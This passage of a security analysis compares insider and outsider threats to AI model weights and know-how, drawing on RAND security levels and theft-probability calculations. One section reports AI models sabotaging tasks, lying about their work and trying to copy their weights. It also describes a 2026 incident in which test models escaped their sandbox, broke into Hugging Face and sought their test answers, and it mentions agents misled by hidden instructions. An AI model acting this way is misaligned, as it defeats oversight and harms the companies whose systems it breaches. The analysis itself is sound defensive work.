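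If both kinds of loss grow by the same proportion, the total rises but the mix does not change. If AI doubled intrusions and left insider losses unchanged, the insiders' share at the connected agency in the invented example would fall from 25% to 14%. At the isolated agency it would fall from 77% to 63%, so insiders would still cause most of the losses. The evidence that AI makes hacking easier is more direct than the evidence about recruitment, so a connected AI developer has more reason than an isolated agency to expect the mix to shift towards intrusion.

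### AI agents that hold credentials

Organisations increasingly give AI agents, models that can carry out tasks with software tools, their own access to files and systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat such agents as potential insiders. It reports that the US military has put models on classified networks and that the military's general AI service has more than 1.3 million users. Most American rules on insider threats refer to a person, so programmes built on them may not cover software.

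In experiments, AI models have sabotaged tasks, lied about what they had done and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour in artificial tests does not mean models will do the same in ordinary use. Their claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff is too strong. A foreign service cannot bribe an AI agent or threaten its family, but it may be able to mislead one with text that a careful employee would ignore.

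An incident in July 2026 shows why the old categories of insider and remote intrusion fit badly. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, where they could reach only an internal service for installing software packages. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's systems and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they looked for the answers to their test.

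The incident was a remote intrusion for Hugging Face. At OpenAI, the models had misused access that the company had given them, and a person who did the same would be considered an insider. OpenAI had set the test but had not meant the models to go outside it. The incident also shows that a network with even one permitted outside connection is not closed.

One way to classify future losses is to ask whose purpose the agent served.

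| What happened | Route |
|---|---|
| An employee tells an agent to copy secrets for him | Insider |
| An outsider steals the agent's credentials or misleads it with hidden instructions | Remote |
| An employee helps an outsider to take control of the agent | Mixed |
| The agent copies secrets although nobody wanted it to | None of the existing routes |

Investigators may find this rule hard to apply, because the agent would be using a valid account and the access logs could look the same in all four cases. An agency might then blame the employee who supervised the agent, much as German investigators blamed spies for leaks that came from a broken cipher.

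Agents could also weaken the protection of a closed network. Someone had to carry the 2008 malware in on a drive. An agent that reads outside documents on a classified network could pick up hidden instructions from one of them, even if the file contained no malware. Getting the secrets out would remain difficult. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked research on attacks by AI systems against the infrastructure that runs them among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

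Nevo's calculation about 50 employees would need to change for agents. It treats each person as a separate risk, but 50 copies of one model share the same flaws, so a trick that works on one is likely to work on many of the others. If the copies always behaved alike and each had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak would be 2% rather than 64%, but all 50 would fail together. Real copies work on different tasks and read different material, so the chance would lie somewhere in between.

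## How much weight AI security plans give to insiders

AI security planners warn strongly about insiders, but most of the defences they recommend address other threats, and the dedicated insider programmes come fairly late. RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists 38 methods of attack, of which five (13%) use human intelligence. Two of the five need no disloyal employee, because the attacker either gains a hold over the whole company, for example by investing in it and later demanding access, or gets the company's leaders to agree to give access, perhaps for payment. The other three, which make up 8% of the list, are bribing or persuading an employee, extorting one, and planting a candidate.

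Those percentages understate the concern about insiders, because RAND's list divides software flaws into four entries by how hard they are to obtain but puts bribes, favours and appeals to ideology in a single entry. RAND also notes that insider threats span many of its categories. For instance, an employee who leaves an extra copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine comes under a different heading from one who takes a bribe.

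Concern about insiders was "an emerging point of consensus" among the 32 people RAND interviewed, although only two of them specialised in insider threats. Their answers about feasibility varied widely for human intelligence methods but relatively little for ordinary hacking. Since most of them worked on other problems, they had no obvious professional reason to exaggerate insider risk, but they probably also had less direct knowledge of it.

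### Which insiders the security levels cover

RAND's SL2 benchmark leaves insiders out of its threat model, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An insider-threat programme first appears at SL3. RAND recommends background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also recommends training employees to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and giving outside testers employees' credentials to find out what a disloyal employee could do.

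SL3 adds about 40 measures, and only four of them come under personnel security. RAND generally advises companies to put one level's measures in place properly before spending on the next, though it lets companies in a hurry start early on measures that take a long time. A company that follows the general advice will work on passwords, encryption and software updates before it starts a full insider programme. The early levels still restrict employees somewhat, since SL1 limits their permissions and logs access to the weights, and SL2 keeps the weights off laptops.

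SL3 is designed to defend against insiders such as disgruntled employees. RAND's descriptions of OC4 and OC5 attackers include people experienced in gathering human intelligence, so an employee recruited by a foreign service counts as part of that service's operation. SL4 adds an advanced insider programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors. At SL5 everyone works under supervision, and strict rules on moving data should stop even approved staff from carrying large amounts of it out of the room.

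*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended this scheme to the techniques and know-how that make models better, such as a new training method. Its levels are ISL1 to ISL5. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some of it away.

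Seven of the 44 attack methods in the 2026 report, or 16%, fall under human intelligence, hardly a larger share than in 2024. They include seduction, risks from former employees, and elicitation (drawing information out of someone who may not notice). Despite this small share, experts at the workshop behind the report consistently ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat.

Much of the concern about insiders in the 2026 report is about carelessness, with employees giving away secrets in casual conversations, at social events and in conference talks. Insiders who mean to betray their employer are therefore less dominant in the report than the ranking suggests.

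The table compares the two schemes. The placing of recruits and planted candidates in the weights column follows from RAND's definitions of attackers.

| Insider | Model weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyal employee acting alone | SL3: screening, reporting, limits on access | ISL3: monitoring of behaviour, formal compartments |
| Employee recruited by a leading state service | SL4 and SL5: integrity tests, supervised access | ISL4 and ISL5: travel rules, reporting of relationships |
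| Candidate planted by such a service | SL4 and SL5: the same measures | ISL4: stronger compartments; ISL5: security clearances |

Personnel measures become more prominent at higher levels. They are three of the 37 additions at ISL3 but four of the ten at ISL5, where companies would need cleared staff, travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely most on compartments, which divide the know-how so that a planted employee can reach only part of it. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They concede that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

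The experts' advice on physical security partly reflected their careers. Some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought they were essential for defending against states. The same may be true of advice on insiders. If RAND had interviewed ten insider-threat specialists in 2024 instead of two, it might have recommended an insider programme earlier.

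The agencies' losses also suggest that insiders are a greater threat to know-how than to weights. Insiders caused all seven of the major losses that consisted mainly of classified documents, which resemble know-how. Among losses of hacking tools, which resemble weights, no single route was clearly the most common. A company can therefore reasonably protect the two at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how only at level 2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

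### What the industry has planned for itself

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, is a group of around 40 people from across the industry. In May 2025 she said it aimed to give American laboratories the option of SL5 protection within three years. She wanted the laboratories to treat AI models as a new type of insider, since a misaligned model might try to take over resources or copy itself out of a data centre.

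Thiergart doubted that the government's usual defences against human insiders would work for AI companies. Security clearances take too long, and a very high proportion of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Extreme compartmentalisation, she said, would have "prohibitive productivity costs". That conflicts with the 2026 report, which makes compartments the central principle for protecting know-how. She proposed that the companies develop new ways of clearing people, whatever their citizenship, but did not describe them. She put more emphasis on radically simplifying systems, which mainly gives outsiders fewer ways in.

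AI companies also publish safety frameworks that promise stronger security for more dangerous models. In 2024, RAND cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and found that such frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand but had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. A promise defined this way covers only the attackers it lists, so a company could promise to stop criminal gangs and ordinary employees but leave out an engineer with direct access to the weights, or one working for a foreign intelligence service. Readers therefore can't tell how much protection a framework promises against insiders unless it specifies which insiders it covers.

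### Nevo's calculation about 50 employees

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that hundreds of people had access to model weights even at the laboratories he thought took security most seriously. He used the example of 50 employees, each 98% certain not to steal the weights, to show why that was too many. The chance that none of them would steal the weights is 36% (he said about 37%), so the chance of at least one theft is 64%. With five such employees, the chance of at least one theft is about 10%.

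The risk falls further if a thief needs an accomplice. Among n employees, the chance that at least two are willing to steal is:

1 − 0.98^n − n × 0.02 × 0.98^(n−1)

That gives 26% for 50 employees and 0.4% for five. Even these figures overstate the danger from people acting on their own, because two willing thieves would have to find each other, and each would risk confiding in someone loyal. But a foreign service that had recruited both could introduce them.

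The calculation assumes that employees decide independently whether to steal, which may not be true. An unpopular decision by the company could anger many of them at once, or a foreign service could target the whole team. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a shared cause, and that each employee has an 11% chance of stealing if it occurs and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The average chance is still 2%, but the results change, as the table shows. The table also gives the results if employees are independent and ten times less likely to steal than Nevo supposed.

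| Chance per employee | 50 readers, one thief enough | 5 readers, one thief enough | 50 readers, two needed | 5 readers, two needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, independent | 64% | 10% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 2% on average, with a shared cause | 46% | 9% | 18% | 1.1% |
| 0.2%, independent | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.004% |

When employees' willingness to steal has a shared cause, the willing thieves cluster in a few bad periods. This makes a theft by a single employee less likely, but it nearly triples the chance that a team of five includes two willing thieves. A two-person rule is therefore weakest when something has turned the whole team against the company, or when one recruiter has reached several of its members.

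Nevo invented the 2% figure to illustrate how little a chief executive can know about his staff, and he did not say whether it covered a year or a whole career. The public record suggests it is too high for any short period. If 200 people at one company could copy the weights, and each had a 2% chance of doing so, the company would have less than a 2% chance of avoiding a theft. Yet the second International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of weights from any developer as of December 2025. Either the chance per person was much lower, few people with access could actually copy the file, or companies missed or concealed thefts.

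Cutting access reduces the risk whatever the exact figure per person. At 0.2% each, going from 50 readers to five still cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to, for example, the low tens, while others thought such a cut was not necessary, feasible or justified.

At SL3, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts output, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. On Nevo's assumption, there is a 33% chance that at least one of those 20 is willing to steal, and a 6% chance that at least two are. To reduce the danger, RAND requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy of the full weights.

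### Sorting the measures by route

Many of the most important measures work against both insiders and intruders. RAND notes that at SL3, defences against employees also hamper outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices.

| Measure | Effect on an insider | Effect on an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| **Both routes** | | |
| Fewer people who can read the weights | Fewer employees are worth recruiting | Fewer accounts are worth taking over |
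| Restricted interfaces | He can use the model but not copy it | The same limits apply to a stolen account |
| Approval by several people | He needs an accomplice | He needs more than one account |
| Output limits | Copying takes much longer | Copying takes much longer |
| **Mainly insiders** | | |
| Vetting and repeated screening | The company may reject or remove him | Little |
| A culture of reporting | Colleagues may report him | Staff may report a suspicious message |
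| **Mainly intruders** | | |
| Prompt software updates | Little, if he already has access | Known flaws no longer let him in |
| Isolation from the internet | Little, unless guards also search people | He loses his way in and out |

Restricted interfaces address Nevo's complaint about access while letting employees keep working. Customers already use models through such an interface. For staff, a company could approve a set of programs that its security team has checked. RAND warns that a program can be dangerous even if it never copies the weights file. For example, an employee could collect all the weights by repeatedly running a program that reads one at a time.

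Researchers who need to run their own code could do so on a server with an output limit. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 people. At that rate, a single thief would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. But compressed or partial copies may work, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. A lone thief would then need about eight years, and an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months. Personal quotas are much better at stopping one insider than at stopping an intruder who has taken over the network. RAND also suggests limiting total output, for example to less than 1% of the model's size each year, which would stop both.

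RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They agreed much more about confidential computing, in which a protected chip decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. This also works against both insiders and remote intruders, because neither should be able to see the decrypted weights. Nevo warned against treating it as perfectly secure. It does not prevent distillation and offers little protection against a sophisticated physical attack. When RAND published its report in mid-2024, the technology was not ready for production use.

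Isolation can protect against insiders as well as remote intruders, depending on how a company does it. Cutting a network off from the internet does little to stop an engineer with a USB drive. For researchers who need full access, RAND describes a room with every external connection disabled and checks on devices going in and out, which hampers insiders too.

Software updates also give limited protection against the most capable intruders. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives companies two days to install critical updates on personal devices and seven on production systems. But updates fix only flaws that the manufacturer knows about. Nevo pointed out that Chinese rules require researchers and organisations with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, so he expected China to know of dozens or hundreds that nobody else did.

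### Which spending depends on the mix

If a measure works equally well against insiders and remote intrusion, its value does not depend on the proportion of thefts that insiders would commit, whereas the value of vetting or software updates does. Suppose that three measures cost the same. Limiting the number of readers prevents 25% of losses by either route, vetting prevents 40% of insider losses, and faster updates prevent 40% of intrusions. The table shows how much each would cut total losses.

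| Insiders' share of expected losses | Fewer readers | Vetting | Faster updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 25% | 30% | 10% |

In this example, vetting is the best purchase only if insiders cause more than 62.5% of losses, and updates are best only if insiders cause less than 37.5%. The public cases are consistent with insiders causing anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters of losses at intelligence agencies, and the share at AI developers could be different. Across that range, the shared measure is never more than five points behind the best choice, while a company that chooses wrongly between vetting and updates can end up 20 points behind.

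The percentages are made up, and a real company would not choose only one measure. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not compensate for a gap elsewhere. A company with excellent patching and no screening would probably gain more from its first background checks than from faster updates, even if most thieves were outsiders. Once it has adopted the measures that work against both insiders and outsiders, and the basic defenses specific to each, its remaining spending should depend more on the mix of insiders and outsiders among likely thieves.

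### Whether to start with insiders

The experts at the workshop behind the 2026 report come closest to saying that insiders should be the first priority, at least for protecting know-how. Nevo's account of recruitment supports them. He said that a competent recruiter is more likely to pose as someone who shares an employee's values than to offer him millions to betray them. Companies imagine the second approach, made by a stranger in a dark alley, and assume their staff would refuse. An employee who wants AI development to slow down, for example, might believe he is helping to weaken the companies' financial incentives. The recruiter may begin with small favours and later threaten to expose them. Loyalty to the company's mission is therefore weak protection, and a recruiter could even exploit it.

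Some insider measures are also worth starting early because they are cheap or slow to build. Training people to report concerns costs little. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only insiders who were caught and does not show how many innocent employees behaved similarly. By contrast, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that building a supply of cleared staff takes sustained investment well before a company needs them.

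Several findings in these sources favour starting with threats other than insiders, though none of the sources argues that companies should ignore insiders. Nevo called hacking through unknown flaws "the bread and butter" of attacks and thought that AI developers' software was unusually insecure. In 2024 RAND did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Many of its experts independently stressed modern, well-built security infrastructure, which lets a security team control and monitor its systems. Even an insider programme depends on such infrastructure, because a company without it could not tell whether an employee had copied the weights.

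It is better to build that infrastructure first, along with the measures that work against both routes, and to start training and reporting at the same time because they are cheap. Intensive vetting is harder to justify early because it can harm hiring and trust. Suppose a company screens 300 employees, of whom 2% would steal the weights. A test that catches 80% of the thieves but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 20 people, 15 of them innocent. If only 0.2% would steal the weights, the same test would flag about 15 people, nearly all innocent. In a small field, a company that repeatedly suspects loyal engineers may lose them to competitors.

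Citizenship rules would be especially disruptive. If Thiergart is right about the number of foreign staff, a company that hired only US citizens would lose people it could not easily replace. The workshop's experts also disagreed about measures that damage productivity and company culture. They mostly accepted that strong protection was necessary and expensive, but argued about whether it was worth the expense for a particular company.

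Harsh rules can also discourage the reporting that an insider programme relies on. At SL2, RAND wants employees to be able to report a lost device easily and without blame. At SL3, it suggests that companies might warn staff of aggressive prosecution for tampering with sensitive files, even when the tampering results from negligence. An employee who made a careless mistake with such a file would then have good reason to hide it.
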